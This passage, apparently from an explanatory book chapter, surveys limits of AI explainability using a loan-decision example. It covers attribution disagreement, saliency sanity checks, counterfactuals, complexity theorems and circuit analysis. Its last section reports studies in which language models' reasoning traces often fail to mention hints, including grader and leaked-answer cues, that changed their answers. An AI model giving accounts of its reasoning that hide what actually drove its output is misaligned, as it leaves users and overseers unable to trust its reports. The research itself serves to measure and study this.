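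In another of Camburu's examples, a simple program scores film reviews. It returns 0.9 if it finds "very good", otherwise 0.7 for "nice", otherwise 0.6 for "good", and 0 if it finds none of them. A review that contains both "nice" and "good" therefore scores 0.7. One could say that only "nice" mattered, since the program stopped before checking for "good". Shapley values instead give "nice" 0.4 and "good" 0.3, because "good" alone would have scored 0.6. Both accounts of which words mattered are defensible, even though everyone can read the program.

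Recent work mostly examines why attribution methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey trace the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, including the baseline and what it means for a feature to be absent. They argue that asking which method is correct usually makes no sense until someone states those choices. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how methods hide features and how they count the joint effects of several features. It then looks for groups of similar inputs for which the explanations agree. A bank using this approach could give attributions to some applicants and withhold them from others.

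Even a single method can give different results when its settings change, according to *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a paper on finding floods in radar images. The paper treats strong disagreement as a warning not to trust one explanation without further checks, but adds that methods can agree and all be wrong.

That is also a problem for the proposal in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) to train networks so that explanation methods agree more about them. This training might make a network easier to explain, or it might just remove a sign that the explanations may be unreliable.

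Changing the model can change the explanation even if the decision stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared different kinds of model that made the same prediction, using 20 datasets. In 76.8 per cent of the pairs, at least one of the three most important features differed, and in 8.0 per cent the models had none of the three in common. The paper attributes this to real differences between the models, so both attributions may be accurate. "Your debts raised the estimate" is therefore a fact about the bank's present network. If the bank replaces that network with an equally accurate one, the same applicant may be refused for other reasons.

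### Testing whether an explanation depends on the network

For images, attribution methods usually produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. If a network recognises a bird and the map highlights the bird, people find the map convincing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depended on the network at all.

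The parameter randomisation test replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting with the last layer and working back to the first. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change. Maps based on simple gradients changed, and so did maps from a method called GradCAM. Maps from Guided BackProp, which ignores negative signals as it traces the output back to the pixels, stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomised.

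In the Integrated Gradients map, the values of individual pixels switched unpredictably between positive and negative, but the outline of the bird remained visible. A person judging the map by eye could have mistaken it for an explanation of a working network.

The researchers also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, so the networks could memorise the answers but learn nothing general about the objects. Guided BackProp still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without using a trained network. An explanation can therefore be highly plausible without being faithful.

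*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) later concluded that the test is unsuitable for ranking attribution methods. It showed that uninformative maps can easily get high scores, since a map of noise also changes when the parameters do. Even a good map should change only to some extent, because randomising the last layers leaves the earlier ones intact, and parts of the network that were very active before are likely to keep a strong influence on the output.

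Researchers still use the test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes it and lists refinements, such as averaging the results over slightly altered inputs. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it alongside other diagnostics and acknowledges the test's shortcomings. One method in that paper, SplitLRP, produced almost identical maps after the last three layers were randomised, scoring about 0.99 and 1.00 on two similarity scales where 1 means no change.

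*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to language models by studying sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler parts that another program can describe. In many settings, standard scores for the quality of the parts and their descriptions were similar for trained models and models with random parameters. Sparse autoencoders don't do feature attribution, but the result shows that a good score can come from a model that has learned nothing.

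The bank's engineers could run a version of the test in an afternoon by scrambling the network's parameters and generating the letters again. If the reasons for refusal stayed the same, those reasons could not have come from what the network had learned. The method would pass if the reasons changed, but the test is fairly easy to pass.

### Questions that attribution does answer

Shapley values show how much each fact about an applicant contributes to the difference between their estimate and the baseline estimate. This is a reasonable way to answer "Why did I get 31 per cent?", as long as the applicant knows who they are being compared with. Someone who asks why the bank treated them differently from the average accepted applicant can get a fairly direct answer.

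Attribution can also help answer the question "Did the network use my postcode?" If the bank replaces absent features with baseline values and calculates the Shapley values exactly, a non-zero number for postcode proves that the output depends on it somewhere. With the averaging rule, a non-zero number might only reflect the link between postcode and income. A value of zero proves less under either rule, because effects can cancel out. In the example above, the curve is back at 0 at x = 2.5, so the attribution is 0, although moving to x = 2 would raise the output to 1.

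A third use is finding mistakes in the data. If missed payments make the largest contribution but the applicant has never missed one, the applicant can see that the file contains somebody else's records. Showing the applicant the whole file might also reveal the mistake, but the attributions indicate which entries to check first.

None of this shows an applicant what to change. Cheon and colleagues used public credit data to measure how often lists of important features would help with that. In one test, they trained a logistic regression model on a FICO dataset of 5,842 people. The model refused 56.1 per cent of them. For each refusal, they listed up to four features with the highest SHAP scores. Four is the number of reasons an American regulator recommends. They then tried every allowed change to each feature to see whether any would lead to acceptance.

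In 77.3 per cent of the SHAP lists and 92.7 per cent of the LIME lists, the person could not have reversed the decision by changing any one of the listed features. Only 41.0 per cent of the refused people could have reversed it by changing any single feature, so even a perfect method would have had no such feature to list for the other 59.0 per cent. But SHAP listed one for only 22.7 per cent, little more than half of the people it could have helped.

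Leaving out facts that nobody can change, such as age, reduced the share of SHAP lists without a useful feature only to 70.3 per cent. Even when a person can change a fact that contributes a lot to the estimate, doing so may not move the estimate across the decision threshold.

### Counterfactual explanations and their problems

A counterfactual explanation starts from the result the applicant wants. The bank's engineers set a target, such as an estimate below 20 per cent, and specify which facts may change and within what limits. A program then searches for the smallest change that reaches the target. It might find that £3,000 less debt would have been enough. Anyone with access to the network can check this by entering the lower debt and reading the new estimate.

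This check is the main advantage over attribution. The claim is about one specific change, so running the network shows whether that change lowers the estimate. This type of explanation also fits what people in the card study usually chose when they wanted to improve their own result.

However, there may be many correct answers. The applicant might also get below 20 per cent with two more years of credit history, or with £1,000 less debt and a slightly higher income. To find the smallest change, the bank has to decide how many pounds of debt equal a year of waiting. An applicant with savings would weigh these differently from one without. The bank could offer several options, but the letter would be longer.

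Cheon and colleagues propose giving each feature a responsiveness score, the share of allowed changes to it that would lead to acceptance, instead of showing the user one best change. In their invented example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would accept this person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works and scores 1, while age scores 0. The score ignores how hard a change is, so the guarantor's score of 1 doesn't help someone who knows no possible guarantor. The researchers suggest a version that takes difficulty into account.

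Some changes are impossible, and others happen only together. Nobody can get younger, and a person who builds a longer account history also gets older. A search that ignores these limits can recommend changes that nobody could make. For some people, no possible change would lead to acceptance. Cheon and colleagues give the example of a model that accepts people under 60 if they have enough savings and refuses everyone older, whatever they have saved. In the test on the FICO data, 22.2 per cent of the refused people had no possible way to be accepted.

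The researchers suggest that a lender could withhold the usual explanation from such people and alert developers or regulators. Alerting someone is sensible, but the lender should also tell the applicants that no change they could make would have altered the decision. That fact is important, and it may be a good reason to contest the refusal.

Real models can also produce curves like the one in the one-feature example. In another test, on a model made of many decision trees, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant who was using 99 per cent of their available credit. The model would have accepted them at 66 per cent, rejected them at 55 per cent, and accepted them again below about 50 per cent. A counterfactual explanation that gave 66 per cent as the target would be true, but an applicant who reduced their credit use further could be refused. For another applicant, with a monthly income of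 4,100, the only change in income that would have secured the loan was a decrease of at least 581.

An honest letter would have to state the range of incomes that would reverse the decision, which would embarrass the bank by revealing that its model behaves absurdly. An attribution list would have hidden the problem, because an applicant who saw "income" on it would assume that more is better. Fewer than 7 per cent of the SHAP and LIME lists in this test contained even one feature for which any change past some threshold, in the direction people would expect, would reverse the decision.

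Counterfactuals can also become outdated. The £3,000 figure applies only to the current network and assumes the rest of the applicant's file stays the same. By the time the applicant has paid off the debt, the bank may have retrained the network or the applicant may have changed jobs. Because a counterfactual leaves out most of what produced the estimate, it is also a poor answer for someone who wants to know why they got 31 per cent.

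### How far better practice can help

Defenders of attribution can fairly argue that many of these problems come from careless use. One remedy is to state the assumptions so that readers know what the numbers mean, and Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. For applicants, the most useful item is probably the baseline. "Compared with the average accepted applicant, your debts added three points" is much clearer than "debts: +3". But the theorem still applies when the baseline is stated. In the example of the line and the curve, the baseline was known to be 0, and the attribution still couldn't distinguish them.

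Another remedy is to use a simpler model. In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its weight multiplied by its distance from the baseline. If £3,000 of debt above the baseline adds three points, paying off £1,000 will remove one, whatever the applicant's starting debt. Logistic regression is linear until its last step, which converts the result to a probability without reversing the direction of any effect. A bank that chose such a model could accurately tell applicants whether each fact raises or lowers the estimate.

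Feature attribution would still need to do more for people who want to know what to change. The 77.3 per cent of SHAP lists without a useful feature came from a logistic regression model, to which the theorem doesn't apply. The attributions measured what had contributed to each refusal, but didn't show what a person can change or how much they would have to change it.

The third reply is to run the model directly on the inputs in question. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, once someone has defined the task precisely, running the model many times can outperform many complicated attribution methods. Calculating the output at 2.1 is enough to tell the line from the curve. The bank can run the model with the lower debt to find out whether paying off a credit card would help. Cheon and colleagues calculate their scores this way, which requires no access to the model's parameters.

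Querying works best when the question is specific and the possible changes are few. If each of the 20 facts can take ten values, checking every change to a single fact takes 180 runs, and checking every change to exactly two facts takes another 15,390. Checking all combinations would take 10^20 runs. A photograph has thousands of pixels, and changing a single pixel rarely corresponds to anything a person would ask about.

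Applicants also can't run the bank's network themselves. The bank could add a calculator to its website that lets refused applicants enter a lower debt or a higher income and see the new estimate. The calculator would answer "what if" questions that a fixed letter couldn't cover, though the bank might worry that people would use it to find out which false figures to enter on the next form.

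## How complete an explanation of a deep network can be

A calculator on the bank's website would answer one question at a time. A consumer group might want a text that people could read in an evening and then use to work out what the network would do with any application. The bank's list of all 12,301 parameters already covers every application, but people can't learn how the network behaves by reading it. Whether a simpler text exists is partly a mathematical question, and two recent papers claim to prove that none exists for complex systems. Other researchers have looked inside networks to see how much of the computation they can describe, and have found different limits.

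### The shortest program

Both proofs measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the thing described. A one-line program can print "01" a million times, so the output has low complexity despite its two million characters. A list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list that can produce it.

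The complexity of a network is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as the network for every input. Changing the programming language changes this length by no more than a fixed amount, because a program in one language can include a translator for the other.

The loan network's complexity can't be much above 393,632 bits, the size of its parameters at 32 bits each. It could be far lower. Finding a shorter program with the same outputs would prove that it is lower, but no general procedure can find the shortest program or confirm that a given program is the shortest. The bank therefore can't be sure that its network has no simple description.

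### Why a simpler explanation must differ from the model

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a function that imitates the model and is simple enough for people to understand. This definition covers the surrogates described earlier, such as short decision trees, but not counterfactuals or lists of factors, which aren't meant to reproduce the model's outputs.

Rao first counts how many simple functions there can be. A program is a string of zeros and ones. There is one empty string, two strings of length one, four of length two, and so on up to 2^k strings of length k, which makes 2^(k+1) − 1 in total. Each program computes at most one function, so at most 2^(k+1) − 1 functions have descriptions of k bits or fewer. For k = 10, the limit is 2,047 functions.

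This is a tiny share of all possible functions. Suppose the bank records each of its 20 facts as a yes or a no, which allows 1,048,576 different applicants. A decision rule accepts or refuses each of them, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules. Descriptions of a million bits or fewer can cover at most one in 2^48,575 of these. For nearly every rule, the shortest description is almost as long as a complete list of its decisions.

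But the bank didn't pick its rule at random. Any rule that a network of this size can compute has a description of about 394,000 bits, well under half the length of the complete list, and training may have produced a much simpler rule. The count shows that short descriptions are scarce, but this network may still have one.

Rao's main theorem is that, for any model, an explanation whose complexity is lower than the model's by more than a fixed margin must give a different output from the model on at least one input. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the network's shortest program has 300,000 bits, and a 5,000-bit rule always gives the same output as the network. The program for the rule would then also be a program for the network, so the network's shortest program would have at most 5,000 bits.

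The theorem guarantees only one such input, and it could be an applicant who can't exist, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years of credit history. The difference can also be small. The minimum Rao derives for the worst error is just the smallest possible gap between two outputs. If the bank rounds its estimates to a hundredth of a percentage point, an explanation that is off by 0.01 percentage points for a single applicant satisfies the theorem.

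Rao nevertheless concludes that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error all at once. He also suggests that the EU's AI Act may contradict itself by requiring "sufficient transparency" from accurate high-risk systems. These conclusions go too far. Rao assumes that the unavoidable error grows with the model's complexity, but the minimum error he proved doesn't depend on it, and a rule that is wrong about one applicant in a million might be acceptable. "Sufficient" transparency also doesn't have to mean an exact copy of the model. The theorem does count against a law that requires a full, error-free explanation in a few pages.

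Another of his results is more encouraging, because it means an explanation can be much shorter if it only has to be right about people who might apply, rather than about every combination of numbers. A crude way to describe a model whose output changes smoothly is to divide the possible inputs into a grid and list one output for each cell. With 20 facts about each applicant and ten steps for each fact, the list has 10^20 entries. Real applicants occupy only a small part of this grid, because facts such as income, rent and debt tend to vary together. If their files varied in only five independent ways, about 100,000 entries would be enough.

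### Four conditions that can't all hold

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, extend the argument to systems such as chatbots and image generators, which produce long outputs and choose them partly at random. They argue that an AI system and its explanation cannot meet four conditions together:

- **A complex environment.** The right output is hard to describe even for someone who already has the input. The measure is conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the right output when given the input, averaged over the cases the system meets.
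- **Good performance.** The system gives a high probability to right outputs. The measure is the logarithm of the perplexity, where perplexity is one divided by that probability. A probability of 1/8 gives a log perplexity of three bits, and certainty gives zero.
- **A short explanation.** This takes the place of an explanation that people can understand, which is much harder to define.
- **Complete faithfulness.** A fixed program can read the explanation and calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes.

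The proof can reasonably use an explanation's length to stand in for how hard it is to understand, because people can't understand one that is too long to finish reading. Someone who read day and night at a normal speed would get through about four billion bits of text in a year. A language model with a billion parameters, which is small for 2026, takes up 16 billion bits. A long, repetitive explanation may be easy to follow, but this doesn't affect the argument, because a shorter explanation could state the pattern.

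A short explanation can still be impossible to understand. The loan network's parameters, rewritten as ordinary characters, would fill about 19 pages. A person could read them in less than an hour, but the numbers would mean nothing to that person, and a measure of length doesn't account for this.

### Where the conflict comes from

The proof uses the fact that an explanation can help transmit a message. Suppose Ben has an input, and Anna wants to send him the right output for it. She sends him a completely faithful explanation of the AI system, which lets him calculate the probability the system gives to every possible output.

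Anna and Ben then use these probabilities to build a code that gives likely outputs short codewords and unlikely ones long codewords. With a good code, an output with a probability of 1/8 needs a codeword of about three bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 needs about ten. The codeword's length is therefore roughly the log perplexity. Anna sends the codeword, and Ben looks it up to get the right output.

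Her whole message consists of the explanation and the codeword. Since it allowed Ben to produce the output from the input, it can't be shorter than the shortest description that does so. This gives the inequality:

explanation length + log perplexity ≥ complexity of the right output given the input − small corrections

One correction is a fixed amount for the decoding program, which is the same for all AI systems and inputs. Another is for marking where the explanation ends and the codeword begins, which takes about 24 bits for an explanation of 4,800 bits. Averaging over many inputs gives the version for the environment as a whole.

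Suppose the right output has a complexity of 5,000 bits given the input, and ignore the corrections. A completely faithful explanation of a system that performs well, with a log perplexity of 200 bits, needs at least 4,800 bits. A 1,000-bit explanation can be completely faithful only to a system with a log perplexity of at least 4,000 bits, which gives the right output a probability of at most one in 2^4,000. In a complex environment, only a system that performs badly can have a short and completely faithful explanation.

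### How much this rules out

The inequality places almost no restriction on explanations of a loan decision, because its right-hand side is at most a constant. A program can always contain the output and print it, so the complexity of an output can't exceed its length by more than a constant, and the bank's yes or no takes only one bit. By the definition, "this applicant is refused with certainty" is a completely faithful explanation of a single decision even though it gives no reasons, because anyone can calculate the probability of both outputs from it.

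Suzuki and Wang point out that their argument also covers the inside of a network if its internal values count as part of the output. The loan network has 200 units between its input and its final output, so including their values adds at most 6,400 bits, or less than a page of characters. An applicant could read all 200 values but would learn nothing from them.

The applications they have in mind are generating text and images, which they discuss without working out any figures. Outputs are longer there, so the inequality can require a longer explanation. For a single question, though, it never requires one much longer than the right answer. If a chatbot's answer fills a page, the inequality requires at most about a page, which most people could read. A completely faithful explanation may have to be much longer, because it has to give the probability of every possible answer, but the inequality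 doesn't show that it must. For images, the inequality could require much more. An uncompressed picture with a million pixels takes up 24 million bits, which would fill more than a thousand pages as text.

The requirement can come near these maximums only if there is hardly any doubt about which output is right. Many different pictures would usually satisfy someone who asks for a cat on a sofa. A good image generator spreads its probability over all of them, so any particular picture has a very low probability and a high log perplexity. This log perplexity may account for most of the picture's complexity and leave little for the explanation to supply.

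Suzuki and Wang anticipate this objection. They prove that the remaining gap can be arbitrarily large, using an environment in which the only right output is a particular random string. The best system gives this string with certainty and has a log perplexity of zero, so a faithful explanation has to contain more or less the whole string. This proves that the conflict can occur, but people rarely ask a chatbot for random strings. Nobody knows how closely ordinary text resembles this example, because nobody can calculate the complexity of the environment. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that real environments are complex enough for the conflict to occur, and support this by observing that no program generated good text until large language models arrived.

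The inequality becomes more demanding when an explanation has to cover many cases. If we treat the files of a million applicants as a single input and the million right decisions as a single output, a faithful explanation of the whole network has to account for all the decisions. If the right decisions follow a complicated pattern and the network captures it, the explanation must contain that pattern too. This again leads to Rao's conclusion that a complete account of a complicated model can't be simple.

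### Local and approximate explanations

Rao's theorem compares two functions over all possible inputs, so it doesn't rule out a simple explanation that matches the model exactly around one applicant. He also shows that, for any given length, the best local explanation has a maximum error no greater than that of the best global one, since a global explanation can also be used locally. The local explanation's error will often be much smaller. The network's behaviour across all applicants might be very complicated, yet "each extra £1,000 of debt adds about one point" could be almost exactly right for people with files like this applicant's.

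Suzuki and Wang state their inequality for each input separately, so it applies to local explanations too. But it applies only to explanations that are completely faithful by Suzuki and Wang's definition. It doesn't cover an explanation that gives the probabilities to the nearest percentage point, or one that describes only part of the system's behaviour. They leave nearly faithful explanations for future work, and recommend that developers explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

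They also accept that some organisations can give up a little performance and use a simpler model. A logistic regression with 20 facts has 21 adjustable numbers, and the bank could print all of them in its letter. If this model predicted repayment as well as the network, the bank would lose no performance by using it.

Most questions users ask don't require a complete explanation. The counterfactual about £3,000 less debt leaves out nearly everything about the network, and neither theorem limits how many such statements the bank can make. Even a global question, such as which facts matter for every applicant, has useful approximate answers. If the bank tested 100 applicants and found that more debt raised the estimate for 97 of them, it could report that.

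Short, local explanations can still mislead, as the theorem about feature attribution showed. The complexity results rule out only explanations that reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly, and an applicant rarely needs such an explanation.

### How researchers find a circuit

None of this helps someone who wants to know what happens inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies this, rests on the assumptions that a simpler algorithm can explain a network's behaviour and that a small part of the network carries out that algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) cites some support for these assumptions, including studies in which only a fraction of a network's units and connections was critical to its performance.

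One well-known circuit in a language model deals with sentences like "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to", where the next word should be "Anna". Researchers usually look for a circuit like this in four steps:

1. They choose a narrow behaviour and collect inputs that produce it.
2. They test which parts of the network matter. For example, they run the network on two sentences with different names and copy the value of one component from one run into the other. If the predicted name changes, that component carries relevant information.
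3. They keep the parts that matter, disable the rest, and count how often this smaller network gives a different output from the complete one. The share of differing outputs is called the circuit error.
4. They work out what each part does, for instance by finding the inputs that activate it most strongly. This is difficult because many units respond to several unrelated things.

In step two, researchers score components one by one because checking every possible circuit in a large network would take far too long. They may therefore miss components that matter only in combination.

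The interpretation in step four also needs a check. Suppose a researcher believes that two units in the loan network stand for "missed a payment this year" and "missed a payment last year", and that a third stands for "missed payments in both years". The interpretation is consistent if, whenever the values of the first two units mean "yes", the third unit's value falls in the range the researcher reads as "yes".

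Other researchers work in the opposite direction. They start with an algorithm the network might be using and look for units whose values correspond to the algorithm's intermediate results. To test a match, they change an intermediate result in the algorithm and make the corresponding change in the network. If the algorithm is a good description of the network, both outputs should change in the same way.

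### Several perfect explanations for one behaviour

Méloux and colleagues asked whether these checks pick out a single explanation. They trained tiny networks on simple logical tasks so that they could list and test every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

There is more than one way to compute the XOR of two inputs, A and B. One method checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only A is 1 or only B is 1.

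| A | B | At least one | Not both | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The existing tests couldn't determine which method the network uses. The methods always give the same result but have different intermediate results, so any evidence would have to come from inside the network. When the researchers started from candidate algorithms, they tried only two, and both passed the intervention test perfectly. Each also matched the network in several places. When they started from circuits, many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a given circuit had several consistent interpretations.

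Several explanations of one event are normal if they answer different questions or differ in detail. Méloux and colleagues ruled out these differences by keeping both the question and the kind of simplification fixed. They found explanations that conflict by making different claims about which units do what.

How much this matters depends on what the user wants to know. Both methods of computing XOR give the same output for all four inputs, so either one correctly answers a "what if" question. But a user might ask whether the bank's network infers something like their ethnic background while computing its estimate. If one perfect interpretation includes that step and another doesn't, the bank can't honestly answer yes or no based on either.

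Networks with six hidden units may not be typical of large ones, where a correct explanation also has to fit many more inputs. But larger networks have far more candidate explanations. Six units can form 64 subsets, while the 200 units of the loan network can form about 10^60. In a network of that size, researchers usually stop after finding one circuit that works, and they can't know how many others would work as well.

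### How a good score can hide missed errors

A circuit can also leave out things that affect the output. The circuit error weights all inputs equally, so it doesn't show whether a circuit matches the network's right answers, its mistakes, or both.

Suppose a model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, and a circuit matches 88 of the right answers and 3 of the 10 wrong ones. The circuit agrees with the model on 91 questions, a high rate overall, but it can't account for 7 of the model's 10 mistakes.

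Such a gap could arise if researchers looked only for the parts of a network that perform a task successfully. When the model makes an error, other parts may have interfered, and the researchers would have removed them. The resulting circuit may well describe how the model reaches a right answer, but it would not fully describe what the model does.

This would be a serious limitation for users, who often want an explanation because an output has surprised them, and that output may be a mistake. An applicant whom the network wrongly refused would be told how it usually reaches the right decision. The clerk, who most needs help with the network's errors, could even become more confident in a wrong recommendation after reading a correct description of the circuit.

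### Open problems

Interpretability researchers can reply that these problems are unsolved, not permanent. The experiments on tiny networks don't prove that large ones must have many conflicting circuits. Nor does a circuit have to miss a model's errors, because researchers can include inputs the model gets wrong when they find and test it. The circuit might then have to be larger, but it would be more complete.

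Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses to the problem of conflicting explanations. Researchers could stop expecting a single explanation and accept any that predicts the network's behaviour or lets people change it reliably. They could make their tests stricter, or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Accepting any explanation that works is enough for many practical purposes, but it wouldn't help the bank answer the question about ethnic background.

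Developers can also change the network instead of the tests. In its work on sparse circuits, OpenAI trained networks in which most of the weights are zero. Each unit then has few connections, which makes behaviours easier to trace. This requires training a new network, so it doesn't explain one that a bank already uses.

The reply is fair. The theorems imply that no method will ever copy a model perfectly in a simpler form, but better methods may well produce better circuits. Progress is hard to measure, however, because a random network can also score well, as Heap and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders. A company that expects better explanations next year still has to decide what to tell people who apply today.

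### What this research can offer users today

For now, circuits are mainly useful to engineers, though users may benefit indirectly. If the bank suspects that its network uses missed payments in a strange way, its engineers can look for units that respond to them, change the values of those units and see how the estimates change. They may then find a fault and fix it before it affects anyone else.

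The bank could tell applicants about such tests, but it would have to word its claims carefully. If changing the units changes the estimates, the units influence the result, although the bank may still be wrong about what they represent. If the estimates stay the same, the bank has learned less, because another part of the network may carry the same information. The bank might then truthfully tell an applicant, "We found no sign that the network infers your ethnic background," but the test can't show that the network does not infer it.

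Any description of a circuit should also state how much of the network's behaviour it covers, with separate figures for right and wrong outputs. A clerk told that a description accounts for, say, 98 per cent of the network's right recommendations but 30 per cent of its wrong ones could see that the description would not help in spotting mistakes.

Circuits are a poor basis for a letter to a refused applicant. Finding one takes specialist work on a narrow behaviour, and the result describes how the network handles a type of case, not why it produced a particular estimate. The applicant mostly wants to know what raised the estimate and what would lower it, and the bank can work out what would lower it without a circuit.

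## What a model's own account of its reasoning is worth

People who use a chatbot can ask it "Why did you say that?" without needing attributions or circuits. Suppose the bank replaces its network with a language model that reads each application and recommends accepting or refusing it. The clerk can ask why it recommended a refusal and get a clear answer within seconds. But the model produces this answer the same way it produces any other text, and nothing guarantees that the answer matches the computation behind the recommendation.

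### Trace, summary and explanation on request

A product could show the clerk any of three texts under the label "reasoning". One is the reasoning trace, which the model writes before its answer. A language model generates each piece of text based on the text so far, so the trace can influence the answer.

Many products show a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw trace, which is hard to read. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who looked for errors in raw traces complained that the traces were long, repetitive and full of abrupt jumps. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), the developer interfaces for Claude and for OpenAI's models return only a short summary, typically written by a cheaper, less capable model. A summary can leave out the step that mattered even when the trace contains it.

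An explanation given on request comes after the answer, so it can't have influenced that answer. It can be accurate only if the model can reconstruct what happened, perhaps from its trace or from some knowledge of its own tendencies.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can't usually check a trace against the real reasons for an answer, because they don't know the real reasons. Turpin and colleagues (2023) got around this by supplying a reason themselves, in the form of misleading cues added to questions, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The cues changed models' answers without appearing in the traces. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

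Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. If a model switched its answer from B to C after reading that a Stanford professor believed C, the hint had very probably caused the change. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the trace revealed the hint's influence.

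Five kinds of written hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the trace revealed the hint's influence in 69.7 per cent of them.

| What the hint claimed | Traces that revealed its influence |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A label in the question marks this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
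| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its rate in the 2025 study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference.

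The faithfulness score also depends heavily on the judge. When Young used a keyword search, with a panel of three models for unclear cases, the overall rate rose to 82.6 per cent. Qwen3.5-27B went from seventh place with 68.3 per cent to first with 98.9. A company that publishes a single faithfulness score for its model should therefore explain how it decided what counted as a mention.

Users who see only the final answer learn much less. In a simple keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the trace, but either way the user doesn't find out about the hint.

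Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses leaving something out with misrepresenting it. A trace condenses a very large computation into a few paragraphs, so it can be faithful but incomplete. In some models, more than half of the traces that the hint test classed as unfaithful were faithful by other tests. Models also mentioned the hint more often when allowed to generate more text, up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings.

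The objection is a good one, and it means the percentages above don't measure how many traces are false. It matters less to a refused applicant, because a trace that leaves out a decisive postcode can mislead them whatever researchers call the omission.

### Two routes from the prompt to the answer

A model can reach its answer through its trace or by a shortcut that bypasses the trace. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe these routes as prompt → trace → answer and prompt → answer. They set three requirements for a faithful trace:

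- Sufficiency means that the trace contains enough information to predict the answer.
- Completeness means that someone who has the trace learns nothing more about the answer from the prompt.
- Necessity means that changing the trace can change the answer.

Suppose the bank's model writes the same trace for 100 applicants: "The debts are high for this income." It recommends refusing the 50 who live in the north of the city and accepting the 50 who live in the south. A clerk who reads only the trace has one bit of uncertainty about each recommendation and can predict it no better than by tossing a coin, but a clerk who also sees the postcode can predict every one.

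information missing from the trace = uncertainty given the trace − uncertainty given the trace and the prompt = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

The result would be zero if the trace were complete. Here, one bit of information affected the recommendation without passing through the trace. To test whether the trace's sentence about debts is necessary to the recommendations, the bank's engineers could change "high" to "low" in every trace and let the model continue from there. If the model still refused everyone from the north and nobody from the south, that sentence would have had no effect on the recommendations.

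A trace can meet all three requirements and still mislead. Suppose the model writes "The debts are too high, so refuse" for the northern applicants and "The debts are manageable, so accept" for the southern ones, although both groups owe the same. The trace predicts every recommendation, and knowing the postcode doesn't improve the prediction. Swapping the traces would also swap the recommendations. But the postcode still decides the outcome, because it determines what the model writes about the debts. Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can change a model's answer by changing the trace, even when the trace never mentions the hint.

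Measuring these properties in a real model is also difficult. Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B, which revealed a hint's influence in 89.4 per cent of cases, with a version of DeepSeek-R1 that did so in 54.3 per cent. Several of their measures correctly ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but one measure of necessity reversed the order.

### Removing and scrambling steps

Researchers can directly test whether a model needs its reasoning trace to reach its answer by editing the trace. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues shortened traces from Claude models and inserted mistakes into them. The effect on the models' answers varied considerably by task.

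*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one step at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, removing a step changed the answer less than 18 per cent of the time, so the paper calls their reasoning "decorative". For OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason, the figure was 74 to 88 per cent on five of six tasks, but only 24 per cent on medical questions. Training for reasoning doesn't always make the steps matter more. When Grok-4 judged the sentiment of a text, its steps mattered less in its reasoning mode than in its ordinary one.

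A low score doesn't prove that the trace had no effect on the model's answer. If two steps mention the applicant's debts, removing either one may not change the answer because the other remains. A trace with a high score affects the answer, but it may not mean what it appears to mean.

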